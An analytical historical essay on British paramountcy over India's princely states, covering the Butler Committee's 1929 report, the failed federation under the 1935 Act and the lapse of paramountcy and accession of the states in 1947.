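The Nizam had little to gain by joining the Chamber. His state held almost a fifth of the people in the princely states, but he would have had one seat, like the ruler of a state a hundred times smaller. He was also about to tell Lord Reading that he and the British government were equals in internal affairs, and joining a group of princes whom the Viceroy had invited for advice would not have supported that claim.

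For the rulers who did take part, the main business was the code of political practice. In 1919 officials and princes had drawn up a list of 23 points on which the states complained of unjustified interference. Ten years later they had settled nine. The Indian States Committee blamed the delay on the way the government repeatedly reached a compromise with the princes, then circulated it to provincial governments and political officers, who reopened the argument. Nobody had ever used the arbitration procedure of 1920.

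### The inquiry of 1927 to 1929

In May 1927, a year after Reading's letter to the Nizam, the new Viceroy, Lord Irwin, met a group of princes at Simla. They asked for a special committee to examine their relationship with the Paramount Power, suggest better ways of consulting them and settling disputes, and look into their grievances. Lord Birkenhead, the secretary of state, appointed one that December. The Indian States Committee, commonly called the Butler Committee after its chairman, Sir Harcourt Butler, also included Sidney Peel, a financier, and William Holdsworth, a legal historian at Oxford.

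Butler knew the subject well, but may have been too close to it. Ashton records that he was the Government of India's foreign secretary from 1908 to 1910, so he had run the department whose conduct the princes wanted examined. No member of the committee came from the states.

Birkenhead asked the committee to report on the existing relationship between the Paramount Power and the states, particularly the rights and obligations arising from treaties, engagements and sanads and from "usage, sufferance and other causes". He also asked it to examine financial and economic relations between the states and British India and recommend improvements. The wording of the first task leaned towards the British side, because the princes' lawyers would argue that usage by itself created no rights.

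When the committee reached Delhi in January 1928, the princes had not prepared their case. The Chamber's standing committee had no permanent office, and many states had never organised their archives. The two sides agreed that the committee would tour the states that winter and hear the formal case in England. Its members travelled about 8,000 miles, visited 15 states, including Kashmir, Hyderabad and Mysore, and questioned 48 witnesses informally. In October and November, Sir Leslie Scott, a member of Parliament and former solicitor-general, presented the princes' case in London.

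Scott spoke for only some of the princes. Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Travancore, Cochin and several other states sent their own written answers to the committee's questionnaire, so the most ambitious legal argument ever made for the princes lacked the support of four of the strongest states.

The committee refused to hear people who claimed to represent the princes' subjects, saying that its terms of reference did not cover their grievances. It did accept their written statements, and it tried to form a general impression of how the states were run. It also declined to deal with petitions from the feudatory chiefs of Bihar and Orissa, who wanted a higher status, and from the Maharaja of Kolhapur's vassals.

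This was a narrow reading of the terms. A writer sympathetic to the states' people attacked the report at length in Triveni, a journal founded in Madras in 1927, and pointed out that even the Maharaja of Bikaner had admitted that the word "States" included their inhabitants. The committee took no oral evidence from those inhabitants, but it plainly thought the subject relevant, since it made pronouncements about what the British owed them.

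### The case for the princes

Scott and four other barristers signed their opinion on 24 July 1928. They began by insisting that the relationship between the states and the Crown was a legal one, although no court could enforce it. No court could enforce obligations between countries that went to arbitration either, they argued, but arbitrators still decided those countries' disputes by legal principles.

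The barristers then argued that each state had been fully sovereign when it first dealt with the British, and that it had handed over some of its powers and kept the rest. Any unassigned power therefore belonged to the ruler. William Hall's standard textbook on international law held that such powers belonged to the British, and treated the treaties as little more than limits the government had set on itself. The barristers said that Hall's view had no legal basis and went beyond anything the Crown had ever claimed.

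The barristers conceded that the British could have acquired a ruler's powers by conquest, but said that the British normally annexed the states they conquered. They argued that once the British had agreed to protect a state instead, they could gain more power only with the ruler's consent, and that taking it under pressure would break the agreement. Each state had made its own agreement, so a concession by one ruler did not show that the British had the same power over another.

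The Crown had to prove that a ruler had agreed. A ruler who let the government do something in his territory, even twenty times, had given permission for those occasions only. If he had protested, the government could not claim that he had silently agreed to more. It also could not rely on a practice that its officials had started while running the state for a child ruler. A sanad could confirm a ruler's powers or add to them but could not reduce them, so Reading could not rely on one of the documents he had cited against the Nizam.

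The barristers thought paramountcy was only a name for the powers that every state had ceded, namely control of its foreign relations and responsibility for its external and internal security. In return, the Crown had to protect the ruler and his lawful successors. If the British wanted to interfere inside a state, they had to show that it was necessary for one of those purposes. They could act against misgovernment that endangered the state itself, but they could not use paramountcy to impose a tariff or commercial policy, which the ruler was free to bargain over or refuse.

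The opinion did not support the princes on every point. They complained that the government judged its own disputes with them, but their barristers told them that the Crown had no legal duty to provide an independent tribunal and that the rulers had simply trusted it to keep its word.

The barristers' treatment of usage was too sweeping. They compared usage to dealings between private individuals and said that it created no rights by itself. But English law lets someone who has openly crossed a neighbour's land for long enough claim a right of way, unless they used force or had permission. Both exceptions would have mattered in India. Baroda, for example, held out against the Telegraph Act for ten years before giving in.

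The definition of paramountcy had a bigger problem. The barristers said every agreement was separate, but also that every state had made the same basic agreement about foreign relations and security. For the five hundred or so states that had no treaty, they had to infer that agreement from sanads, lesser engagements or conduct.

### The committee's answer

Butler and his colleagues accepted much of this. They agreed that the states' relationship was with the Crown, that the treaties still bound both sides, and that officials should not read the treaties as if they were one document. But they did not think the relationship was "merely contractual", and called it "a living, growing relationship shaped by circumstances and policy".

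The committee saw the problem with the common agreement at once. It wrote that nobody had produced any evidence of one, and that the barristers could infer it only by reading the treaties as a whole, which the barristers themselves had said was wrong. This was the committee's best point. Its next argument, that the princes' own list of grievances admitted a wider paramountcy than their barristers allowed, was poor. By complaining, the princes admitted that the Crown had exercised wider powers, not that it was entitled to them.

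The committee replied that the states had never been independent in the international lawyer's sense, since nearly all had already had an overlord. This weakened the barristers' premise. However, British authorities had called the princes sovereign when it suited them. Pillai (2025), in *From international to imperial*, describes how the Company seized the property of the late raja of Tanjore, whose power barely reached beyond his fort. When his widow sued, the Company's lawyers argued that he had been an absolute sovereign, so the seizure was an act between states that no ordinary court could review. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for India, accepted this in 1859. In 1912 an English judge dismissed the Gaekwar of Baroda from a divorce case because he was a foreign sovereign.

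These rulings concerned who could be sued, and they did not make Tanjore or Baroda members of international society. But the government had relied on a raja's sovereignty to keep his widow's property, so it could not easily argue that this sovereignty had always been slight.

The main disagreement was about usage, which the committee said "lights up the dark places of the treaties." It pointed out that Parliament had named usage as a source of jurisdiction in the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1890 and that the Privy Council had also recognised it. Child heirs gave the committee a persuasive example, because treaties seldom explained who should govern in their place, someone had to, and the British had done so for generations.

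The committee's other major example was the chief minister whom the Company had pressed on the Nizam of Hyderabad in 1804, although the treaty of 1800 plainly ruled out such interference. The committee presented this as proof that Britain had needed to go beyond the treaties from the beginning, but it is at least as strong evidence that Britain had broken one. Long practice can settle what a vague agreement means, but the committee never explained how such practice could cancel a clear promise to a ruler who had little power to resist.

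The committee's argument was stronger when it described the consequences of the barristers' definition, which limited paramountcy to foreign relations and security. The government had intervened to suppress torture and the burning of widows, and had run famine relief in states whose administrations had collapsed. The definition did not obviously cover any of this. The barristers thought the Crown had to negotiate with rulers over inhuman customs, but most people would have preferred the committee's version of paramountcy on this subject.

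The committee sorted British powers into external affairs, defence and protection, and intervention, but said that these were illustrations, not a definition. Like others before it, it had tried and failed to find a formula that covered them all. New conditions might arise at any time, so "Paramountcy must remain paramount", it concluded, "defining or adapting itself according to the shifting necessities of the time". It said the princes need not worry, because paramountcy also protected them from destruction or annexation.

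Nobody can list every future emergency, so it is reasonable to draft a power in broad terms, but the power can still have limits. The committee itself suggested that the British should not override a state for the economic benefit of British India alone, and should consult the states where possible before signing foreign treaties that affected them. Under a recent resolution, the government also had to offer a ruler a commission of inquiry before deposing him or cutting his powers for misrule. All of these limits could have gone into a code, but the princes had nobody other than the British to enforce it.

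Jurists also puzzled over the committee's statement that the states came under neither international law nor ordinary domestic law, but under rules forming "a very special part of the constitutional law of the Empire". *Sovereignty and Paramountcy in India* questions how much this phrase means.

### How often the British intervened

To show that it could safely leave the decision to the Viceroy, the committee reported that the government had actively interfered in the administration of individual states only eighteen times in the previous ten years.

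| Reason for intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| Maladministration | 9 |
| Gross extravagance or serious financial trouble | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 5 |
| Total | 18 |

In three of these cases the ruler lost his powers. The committee called this "no bad record", and the number was small given that the two upper classes alone had 235 states. Some princes had even told the committee that the government should have stepped in sooner.

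The figures do not cover railways, customs, mints and telegraphs, the subject of most of the princes' complaints, or a Resident's private advice. They also reflect a policy that the next Viceroy could change. The eighteen cases may show neglect as much as restraint. Ashton finds that the British had deliberately cut intervention to a minimum to keep the princes as allies, and that standards of government in the states fell quickly as a result.

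The committee also declared that relations between the British and the states had "in the main been one of remarkable harmony". Scott and the states had given it a long list of disputes covering more than a century. The committee had not asked the government for its side, because a committee was not a court and could not pass judgment. That was a fair reason for leaving the individual cases undecided, but it weakened the general verdict of harmony.

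### What the princes won

The barristers had told the princes that the Crown could not hand its duties to anyone outside its control. They compared the treaties to a private contract that depends on one party's personal qualities, as when someone hires a particular artist to paint a portrait and does not have to accept another. The rulers had promised loyalty to the British Crown in return for its protection, and the Crown could not transfer that loyalty to a third party without asking them.

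The committee agreed with the barristers' conclusion. It said that self-government for British India was outside its inquiry but that the princes were gravely worried about it. It therefore recorded its "strong opinion" that Britain should not transfer them, without their agreement, to a relationship with a new government answerable to an Indian legislature. It based this on the "historical nature" of their relationship with Britain, having just rejected the barristers' clearer reason, that the relationship was a contract. If paramountcy could keep adapting to the needs of the time, it is not obvious why it could not adapt to a change of government in Delhi.

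The committee also recommended that in future the Viceroy alone should act for the Crown in dealing with the princes. Legally, the Crown's agent was the governor-general in council. Each civil member of that council was responsible for a department of British India, and none represented the states. The political secretary could attend and explain a case, but he could not discuss it as an equal or vote. The committee admitted that the change would make little practical difference, since the Viceroy already handled most of the work, but thought it would please the princes and reassure them that their opponents were not also their judges.

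The committee rejected a more ambitious scheme for a states council of three princes or state ministers, two Englishmen new to India and the political secretary. The council would have directed the Political Department and met the Viceroy's council to settle common questions. The committee doubted that British India would accept equal voting power with the states, or that many princes would take orders from other princes. It also thought any kind of federation "wholly premature".

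The Butler Committee accepted that the states had a claim to part of the customs duties collected at British Indian ports, which their subjects helped to pay. But it also wanted the states to contribute to imperial expenses, and Triveni suspected that the princes had been thinking only of their share of the duties.

### How people received the report

The princes were nervous before the report came out. In February 1929 the Chamber passed a resolution, and according to Hansard, a member of the Commons asked whether the government could reassure the princes about the British connection and their treaties. The minister, Lord Winterton, had read about the resolution only in the newspapers. An article in the journal Triveni reported that the princes and their diwans went unusually quiet after publication, and interpreted this as a sign that they knew they had lost. They had asked for clear limits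 on British power, and the committee had instead asserted British paramountcy more forcefully than Minto or Reading had.

Conservative newspapers in Britain welcomed the report, as did Sir Michael O'Dwyer, a former governor of the Punjab and a fierce opponent of Indian nationalism. Many Indian politicians and newspapers denounced it as an attempt to drive a wedge between British India and the princely states. They objected most to the passage about consent, because it could let a few hundred hereditary rulers hold up self-government for everyone else. To get round this, the *Manchester Guardian* suggested that Britain tell the princes it was going to leave, give them notice to make new agreements with its successors, and help them get fair terms, which is close to what happened in 1947.

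The states' people disliked British interference, but where a prince ruled without a constitution it was their only protection. The Indian States' People's Conference, which campaigned for elected government in the states, had asked the committee for limited and clearly defined intervention, with a proper investigation beforehand in each case. The writer in Triveni argued that either the British or the princes' own subjects had to control them. If the princes had won their case against the British without giving their subjects any rights, they would have become more autocratic.

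For the same reason, the writer thought the princes were wrong to ask to deal with the Viceroy alone. A busy Viceroy would rely on his political secretary, so the department the princes complained about would gain power. They would also lose the chance to be heard by the Indian members of the council, who might have been more sympathetic. The writer suspected snobbery, and saw the committee's proposal to consider recruiting political officers from English universities as a way of keeping Indians out.

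The states' people could use one part of the report. The committee said that if the British protected a ruler against a rebellion, they had to find out its cause and make him put right any legitimate grievances. If his subjects widely wanted a different form of government, the British would have to keep him on his throne but suggest reforms that would satisfy his subjects. Triveni called this a victory. The committee added that no such case had yet arisen and that none was likely to if princes ruled justly. It recommended that princes follow Irwin's advice: a fixed allowance for the ruler, secure jobs for officials and independent judges. By then people's conferences in Hyderabad, Kathiawar, Rajputana and elsewhere had been calling for responsible government, but the committee had decided not to hear oral evidence of that sort.

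Later historians have been more interested in the princes' legal campaign than in its failure. Pillai sees Scott's work as a "legal turn" in the politics of the states. Pillai also summarises an argument from Saksena's book on sovereignty and the princes (2023) that by the 1920s and 1930s the princes had dropped the older claim to undivided sovereignty and taken up the British idea that it could be split. The two sides disagreed about where to split it, as British officials wanted the division to depend on imperial interests and the princes wanted it to depend on the consent of each state. Copland, in *The princes of India in the endgame of empire, 1917-1947*, also treats the princes as significant players in the politics of the period and rejects the picture of them as British puppets.

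The campaign of 1928 supports the view that the princes were not simply puppets, since they hired a former solicitor-general to argue that the British had exceeded their powers. But Pillai also notices how rarely "the people" appeared in these debates. In most of the states, the consent that the barristers were defending was the ruler's alone.

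## The failed federation, 1930 to 1939

In November 1930 the princes' representatives told a conference in London that the states were ready to join British India in a federation. The year before, the Butler Committee had called any such scheme premature. The British government took up the idea and Parliament made it law in 1935, but the princes turned it down in 1939.

### Why the princes agreed in 1930

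The Viceroy, Lord Irwin, had announced the Round Table Conference in October 1929, hoping to prevent the Indian National Congress from starting a civil disobedience campaign. Congress began its campaign anyway and stayed away from the first session. The princes agreed to attend, but Ashton shows that they wanted different things from the conference.

The princes who ran the Chamber's standing committee, including the rulers of Bikaner, Patiala and Bhopal, had just lost the argument over paramountcy. They planned to support a new constitution only if the British agreed to interfere less. In August 1930 Panikkar and Kailas Haksar, both advisers to the Chamber, drafted a scheme that gave the states full internal autonomy and a supreme court to protect it. In return, British India would get a central government answerable to its own legislature.

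Hyderabad had more to fear from a self-governing British India. The state had no coast and depended on neighbouring provinces for its trade. The Resident, Terence Keyes, warned the Nizam that such a government would encourage attacks on Hyderabad's Muslim ruling class, and that he would be safer inside a federation. The Nizam's finance minister, Akbar Hydari, then proposed a small federal assembly, with 36 members from the provinces, 24 from the states and 12 nominated by the Crown. His first draft would have abolished British India's central government.

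Mirza Ismail, the diwan of Mysore, hoped to end his state's tribute, which made up a third of the 74 lakh rupees that the states still paid each year. He also worried about the growing demands from the states' subjects for an end to autocracy.

On 2 November, a fortnight before the conference opened, the princes' delegation agreed on a federation to handle matters of common concern. This astonished Irwin, who had predicted a month earlier that the princes would ask for a consultative body "before they burn any boats".

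The British parties had expected a united Indian demand for Dominion status, the self-government that Canada and Australia had, and they welcomed the offer because federation gave the conference something else to discuss. A bloc of princes in the central legislature would also make it safer to give Indian politicians some power there. Samuel Hoare, who became secretary of state for India the next year, told fellow Conservatives that Britain could "yield a semblance of responsible government" and still keep control. Tej Bahadur Sapru, who led the Indian Liberals, wanted real responsible government, but he had concluded that British India would gain no power at the centre unless the states joined. He helped the Maharaja of Bikaner write the speech accepting federation on the princes' behalf.

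### The Act of 1935

Under the *Government of India Act, 1935*, the provinces of British India would enter the federation automatically. A state could enter only if its ruler signed an Instrument of Accession and the Crown accepted it, a method used again in 1947. In the instrument, the ruler would list the subjects on which the federal legislature could make laws for his state, and any limits on those laws or on what federal officials could do there. He would keep his other powers. Parliament could later amend parts of the Act, but it could not extend federal power over a state unless the ruler signed a further instrument.

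The subjects that caused the most trouble were customs, excise, salt, corporation tax, the post, currency and railways. Defence and most foreign affairs would also be federal, but the Governor-General, not Indian ministers, would run them. He also had a special responsibility to protect the rights of the states and the "rights and dignity" of their rulers.

Paramountcy would remain outside the federation. A representative of the Crown would exercise it, in a post separate from the Governor-General's, although the same man could hold both. A ruler who joined would therefore have to deal with a federal government as well as the Political Department.

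| House | British India | States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of State (upper) | 156 | 104 | 260 |
| Federal Assembly (lower) | 250 | 125 | 375 |

The states had two-ninths of India's people but would have 40 per cent of the seats in the upper house and a third of those in the lower. Rulers would appoint these members. Most of the larger states had seats of their own. Smaller states shared seats, usually taking turns to choose a member of the upper house and choosing one jointly for the lower. The Act also rewarded rulers who joined early. For the first twenty years, if at least a tenth of the states' seats in either house stayed empty, the members already appointed by rulers could choose people to fill up to half of the vacancies.

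### How many states had to join

The federation could start only when enough rulers had joined to choose 52 of the states' 104 members in the upper house, and when their states held at least half of the states' total population. The Act's schedule, *Representatives of Indian States*, gives that total as 78,981,912, using the 1931 census, so half was 39,490,956. The eight most populous states together held slightly more than that.

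| State | Population | Seats in upper house |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 14,436,148 | 5 |
| Mysore | 6,557,302 | 3 |
| Travancore | 5,095,973 | 2 |
| Kashmir | 3,646,243 | 3 |
| Gwalior | 3,523,070 | 3 |
| Jaipur | 2,631,775 | 2 |
| Baroda | 2,443,007 | 3 |
| Jodhpur | 2,125,982 | 2 |
| Total | 40,459,500 | 23 |

If all eight refused, the other states would have 81 seats in the upper house, far more than they needed, but would fall about 970,000 people short of the population requirement. The eight rulers could therefore block the federation, but they could not start it by themselves because they were 29 seats short. At least 27 rulers had to sign, because only 18 states had more than one seat and those 18 had 43 seats together, so at least nine more rulers were needed.

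Hyderabad could not block the federation alone. But if the Nizam stayed out, the British would need 61 per cent of the remaining states, by population, to join instead of half.

The British therefore had to satisfy both the great states and many middling ones, and the two groups had already quarrelled over seats. In 1932 the larger states had asked for an upper house of fewer than 200 members, with seats allocated by importance and population. The middling states wanted more than 250, so that every prince with his own seat in the Chamber of Princes could also have one in the federation.

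### What the princes objected to

The alliance of 1930 soon broke up. In March 1931 the Nawab of Bhopal, with Bikaner's support, narrowly beat the Maharaja of Patiala in the election for Chancellor of the Chamber. Patiala responded by attacking the federation. He and the ruler of Dholpur proposed that an enlarged Chamber choose all the states' members, which appealed to small states that would never have their own seats. Mysore, Baroda and Travancore would not have let other princes choose for them. Ashton's account of these feuds draws on Ramusack's research.

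Money also divided the princes. In 1932 some states kept about 182 lakh rupees a year in customs duties that would normally go to a federal government. Nawanagar, a port state in Kathiawar, accounted for 44 lakh of this. Its customs receipts had risen from about 10 lakh in 1922–23 to 79 lakh in 1926–27. The Government of India then put a customs barrier between Kathiawar and British India, and allowed Nawanagar's ruler, the Jam Sahib, only 2 lakh a year from goods that crossed it. He became one of the federation's fiercest opponents, and in 1932 the Chamber of Princes elected him Chancellor.

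The Chamber's leaders made little progress on paramountcy. At a meeting in Simla in September 1932, Bikaner and Bhopal asked for tribunals that could make binding decisions in disputes with the British. Hydari and the Maharaja of Rewa objected that princes under attack from democrats should not weaken their protector. Bikaner and Bhopal had to settle for advisory tribunals. They had supported federation largely to limit British interference, so they now had much less reason to want it.

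Joining also meant giving up some sovereignty, which few princes had understood, according to the Nizam's legal adviser, Walter Monckton. *The All-India Federation, or the first failed accession* (2026) describes this loss of sovereignty as central to their refusal. The princes believed their authority came from the Crown's recognition, and they feared that a federal government run by British Indian politicians would come between them and the Crown.

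### Congress, the states' peoples and Rajkot

Congress objected to the Governor-General's reserve powers and to the states' unelected members. If all 125 voted together in the lower house, a party opposed to them would need 188 of the 250 British Indian seats for a majority. At the second Round Table Conference in 1931, Gandhi asked the princes to let their subjects elect these members and to accept a guarantee of basic rights. They refused, and he did not press them. In 1934 the All-India States' People's Conference told him that he had done the states' people "a grave wrong" if he meant to accept such a constitution.

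For some years Congress offered the states' people little more than sympathy. Its Working Committee said in August 1935 that they would have to carry on the struggle themselves. In 1937 Congress won clear majorities in six of the eleven provinces, and that October Congressmen from outside Mysore helped start a civil disobedience campaign there. The movement spread to Hyderabad, Kashmir and Travancore, but the small states of Orissa and the Deccan were the most vulnerable. In January 1939 unrest in Ranpur, in Orissa, ended in the murder of the British political agent. That month the ruler of Aundh, in the Deccan, introduced a constitution under which an assembly could dismiss his ministers.

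British officials believed that Congress was trying to force elections on the states so that it could capture the federal legislature. Ashton instead traces the campaigns to a struggle inside Congress between its leaders and dissidents looking for new supporters. This explains why outside politicians became involved, but not why so many people in the states joined them.

Rajkot, in Kathiawar, had only 75,540 people and shared a single seat in each federal house with three other states. In 1938 its people began campaigning against the ruler's trading monopolies and style of government. In December the ruler agreed with the Congress leader Vallabhbhai Patel to appoint a committee of ten to draft reforms, with Patel recommending seven of the members. The next month he rejected most of Patel's names. Congress blamed the British Resident for this, and the protests resumed.

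Gandhi had grown up in Rajkot, where his father had been diwan. He argued that the British, as the Paramount Power, had to make the ruler keep his word, and on 3 March 1939 he began a fast. He ended it four days later, when the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, offered to send the dispute to the Chief Justice of India, Sir Maurice Gwyer. Gwyer decided in Patel's favour. But Muslims and other groups then demanded places on the committee, the ruler's side kept resisting, and in May Gandhi renounced the award, saying that his fast had been coercive. Rajkot's people had not won their reforms, but other princes could see that a protest in a minor state had reached the Viceroy, and that he had let a judge decide between a ruler and his critics.

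### Linlithgow's negotiations

Linlithgow became Viceroy in April 1936 and wanted the federation running within two years. That October he sent three officials to explain the Act to the princes and ask what limits they wanted. One of them, Francis Wylie, found that the rulers he met feared an influx of federal officials they could not control. Bikaner, who had spoken for federation in 1930, now asked for 116 limits, and Patiala asked for 40. The Nizam wanted to keep his own currency and postal system and much of the control over his railways. He also wanted Britain to guarantee his dynasty with troops drawn only from peoples not hostile to his government.

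Linlithgow concluded that the states would not join the federation if it cost them money. In August 1937 he suggested letting them keep what they already received from customs, salt, corporation tax and the excises on matches and sugar. The secretary of state, Lord Zetland, feared another fight with Winston Churchill and other Conservatives who had opposed the Act. The two men argued until June 1938, when Zetland gave way on matches and sugar only.

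The general offer went out in January 1939, and the princes had six months to reply. By then their main objection was that their treaty rights were poorly protected. If the federation broke the terms of a ruler's instrument of accession, he could go to the Federal Court, but for any treaty right outside the instrument he had to rely on the Governor-General's special powers. The princes had seen how reluctant provincial governors were to use similar powers against agitators who crossed into the states, since Congress ministries might resign in protest. They wanted their treaty rights written into the instruments, where a court could enforce them. A committee under Hydari rejected the offer in April because it did not allow this, and a larger meeting in Bombay endorsed the decision in June. The meeting added that it did not believe the British meant to rule out federation.

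British officials privately thought the princes' doubts were reasonable. Sir Findlater Stewart, the senior civil servant at the India Office, wrote in March that Britain could promise to honour its treaties with the Nizam only "if it could". In July Zetland admitted to Linlithgow that the government shared these doubts while telling the princes to trust in British good faith. On 11 September, just after the Second World War began, Linlithgow suspended the negotiations.

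### Was federation ever likely?

Ashton thinks most of the states, though not Hyderabad, would probably have joined if the British had made their offer before the Congress campaigns. There is good evidence that London caused the delay. In September 1935 the Government of India wanted to ask the princes to commit at once and settle the details afterwards. The India Office insisted on several rounds of drafts and comments, expecting that the princes would "swim into the net" if it was a little patient.

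An earlier offer might still have failed. Bikaner and Patiala were already hostile when Wylie visited them, months before the Mysore campaign, although Wylie thought the princes' demands left room for a bargain. Ashton also underestimates how many states had to join. He argues that the federation could have started without Hyderabad if every other ruler with a salute of 17 guns or more had accepted. By the Act's table, those 23 states had just enough people, about 39.6 million, but only 44 of the 52 seats required.

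The historian R. J. Moore thought the scheme unworkable in any case, because it satisfied neither Congress nor the Muslim League. Ashton replies that Congress might have worked it in practice, and that the League's opposition hardened late. In November 1939 the League's leader, Muhammad Ali Jinnah, demanded a complete reconsideration of the Act, and four months later the League called for independent Muslim states.

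Pillai warns against treating the failure as inevitable. In *Sarath Pillai on the Influence of Nineteenth Century German Thought*, an interview by Rajagopalan, he describes the 1930s as a time when Indians were debating several possible constitutions and did not yet assume that the result would be a single nation-state. Advisers to the princes admired the German constitution of 1871, which had let kings and dukes keep their sovereignty inside a federation and deal with the centre on different terms. This supports Copland's view that the princes were serious political players, but it does not show that enough of them would have signed.

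On balance, federation was possible but never likely. The princes wanted protection against both the Political Department and Congress. The British refused to give up paramountcy, and by 1939 they privately doubted that they could protect the princes from an Indian government for much longer.

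## The lapse of paramountcy and the accession of the states, 1946 to 1949

In March 1942, when Britain wanted Indian support in the war, the minister Sir Stafford Cripps said that states which stayed out of a future Indian union would remain in exactly the same situation as before, and that Britain would keep no imperial troops in the country unless an Indian government asked for them. These statements conflicted, because Britain's treaties with the states promised protection, which required troops. In 1946 the new Labour government sent Cripps back as one of the three ministers in the Cabinet Mission to negotiate India's independence, and this time the ministers gave up the treaties.

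### What lapsed

The Cabinet Mission set out its policy on the states in a memorandum of 12 May 1946. Once British India governed itself, Britain would have too little influence there to carry out its duties as Paramount Power, and it would not keep troops in India for that purpose. Britain would therefore stop exercising paramountcy. The states would lose the rights that came from their relationship with the Crown and regain all the powers they had surrendered to it. To fill "the void", they would have to enter a federation with the new government or governments or, failing that, make "particular political arrangements" with them.

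Parliament turned this policy into law in section 7 of the Indian Independence Act of July 1947. On 15 August British India would become two dominions, India and Pakistan, and the Crown's suzerainty over the states would lapse. So would all its treaties with the rulers, all its obligations to them, and every power it held in the states by "treaty, grant, usage, sufferance or otherwise", including those the Political Department had built up since the 1860s.

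Neither dominion inherited the Crown's treaties with the states or its powers over them. If India had taken over the treaties, it would have owed the rulers protection, but it could also have claimed the Crown's powers to recognise their heirs, police the railways in their territory and remove them for misrule. Without the treaties, it would owe the rulers nothing and have no authority over them. Sir Conrad Corfield, the head of the Political Department, pointed out that a state would even be free to imprison the postmaster of an imperial post office, though it might then lose its postal service.

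Corfield's example comes from Menon's *The Story of the Integration of the Indian States*, finished in 1955. V. P. Menon was the Viceroy's constitutional adviser and then the senior official in charge of India's policy on the states, so he was very well informed and wrote from the Indian government's side.

Menon wanted the Act to leave commercial and financial agreements in force. Corfield objected that the states had not made these agreements freely, citing the salt agreements with Jaipur and Jodhpur. This was an old complaint of the states, and the Political Department was now using it to cancel the agreements. The secretary of state sided with Corfield, but after Congress leaders predicted chaos, he added a proviso that kept agreements on customs, transit, communications and posts in force until one side denounced them.

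He would not make an exception for the smallest states. B. N. Rau, a constitutional lawyer, had pointed out that 327 petty rulers, whose states averaged 20 square miles and 3,000 people, could imprison a subject for three months at most. They would acquire the power of life and death almost overnight.

### Had Britain abandoned the princes?

The British argued that they could neither enforce paramountcy after they left nor hand it to someone else. The first point was hard to dispute. Their refusal to transfer it followed the Butler Committee's 1929 opinion that the states should not pass to an Indian government without the states' agreement. Menon suspected that the Labour government also feared a Conservative rebellion if it gave the Crown's treaty rights to Congress.

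On 2 June 1946 the Nawab of Bhopal, then Chancellor of the Chamber of Princes, wrote to the Viceroy, Lord Wavell, that the Crown should not leave the states at the mercy of British India, like "a sort of no man's child". He asked Wavell not to treat friends this way when they had kept their promises in good times and bad. But eight days later the Chamber's standing committee welcomed the mission's declaration on paramountcy. Corfield had just told its members that the lapse would put them in the best possible bargaining position.

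The nawab's argument had some merit, because Queen Victoria had promised in 1858 to keep the treaties and Parliament was cancelling them without asking each ruler. But the princes had spent twenty years trying to limit paramountcy, and many welcomed its end. They wanted British protection without British interference, which no government in London could have provided from 4,000 miles away.

Britain could, however, have offered to have relations with any state that chose to stand alone. Lord Mountbatten, who replaced Wavell in March 1947, ruled out dominion status for such a state. When the Raja of Bilaspur asked whether Britain would have any relations with states that joined neither dominion, Mountbatten called the question hypothetical, which left the rulers with no assurance that even Britain would recognise the independence they were regaining.

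Congress denied that the princely states would regain sovereignty when paramountcy lapsed. Its leader Jawaharlal Nehru argued with Jinnah and Corfield about this at a meeting on 13 June 1947. Nehru said that a sovereign state had to be able to conduct foreign relations and declare war, and that the Indian states could do neither. Jinnah replied that they were sovereign except where they had signed powers away, and could refuse to join either dominion. Nehru conceded that they did not have to join, but insisted that they would have to reach some arrangement and could not declare independence first. The next day the All-India Congress Committee refused to admit any state's right to declare independence.

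Jinnah and Corfield had the stronger legal argument. The mission had plainly offered the states an alternative to federation. Nehru's tests of sovereignty were also circular, since the states lacked the powers he required only because the British had taken them, and the British were now giving them back. Nehru's stronger point was that very few of the 562 states could claim even partial sovereignty. Jinnah's principle also suited Pakistan, because nearly all the states lay within or next to India, and he applied it less strictly to states in Pakistan. He promised to respect their independence, but in March 1948 his government pressed the Khan of Kalat, in Baluchistan, into acceding after seven months of independence.

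### Accession on three subjects

The princes were already divided. The Nawab of Bhopal wanted them to stay out of the Constituent Assembly, which was writing India's constitution, until it accepted their conditions. The Maharaja of Bikaner argued that only a strong central government could protect the states once the British had gone, and that the princes' own subjects wanted one. In April 1947 Nehru warned that the country would treat any state outside the Assembly as hostile. Ten days later representatives of Baroda, Bikaner, Cochin, Jaipur, Jodhpur, Patiala and Rewa took their seats.

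On 25 June India's interim cabinet agreed to set up a States Department, with Vallabhbhai Patel as minister and Menon as its secretary. Menon told Patel that the lapse of paramountcy was the greatest disservice the British could have done to India or the rulers, but that it also gave them "a clean slate, unhampered by treaties". The princes were about to lose the treaty rights over which they had rejected federation in 1939.

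Menon proposed to ask each ruler to accede on defence, external affairs and communications only. Rulers had never controlled defence or foreign policy under the British, and the Cabinet Mission had already suggested giving all three subjects to a future union. India would ask for no money. Corfield, who remembered the years of fruitless haggling before the war, threw up his hands when he heard the plan, but Menon thought the lack of time might help.

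Patel announced the offer on 5 July in a statement that Menon had drafted with Lincoln's first inaugural address in mind. He said it was better to "make laws sitting together as friends than to make treaties as aliens", and that Congress was no enemy of the princes. He told them that the alternative to co-operation was anarchy, which would ruin great and small.

Mountbatten was no longer neutral either. At Menon's request, and with the cabinet's approval, he had agreed to persuade the rulers to accede. In his *Address to a special Full Meeting* of the Chamber on 25 July, he told them that the states would become independent "technically and legally" and were free in theory to join either dominion, but that geography tied the vast majority to India. He warned that states that stayed out might be unable to buy modern weapons, and that ending the existing links would bring chaos that hurt the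 states first. He said the rulers had to accede before 15 August, and that they would then keep "all the practical independence that you can possibly use".

Parts of this speech were misleading. Mountbatten said that he still had to persuade the Indian government to accept these terms, though Patel had publicly offered accession on the three subjects three weeks earlier. He also assured the rulers that by defence he meant protection against outside attack, "not... internal security". But Menon had recommended the plan to Patel on the understanding that a ruler who acceded on defence gave India the right to send forces into his state whenever its internal stability was threatened. Menon thought this was the best answer to critics who found the terms too generous.

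A committee of rulers and ministers settled the documents in six days. There were three versions of the Instrument of Accession.

| Rulers | Number | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Those with full powers | 140 | India could make laws on the three subjects; the ruler kept everything else |
| Those with wide but incomplete powers | Over 70 | Accession on terms that stopped the ruler from using more power than he had before 15 August |
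| Holders of estates in Kathiawar and Gujarat | Over 300 | India took all the remaining powers that the Crown had exercised |

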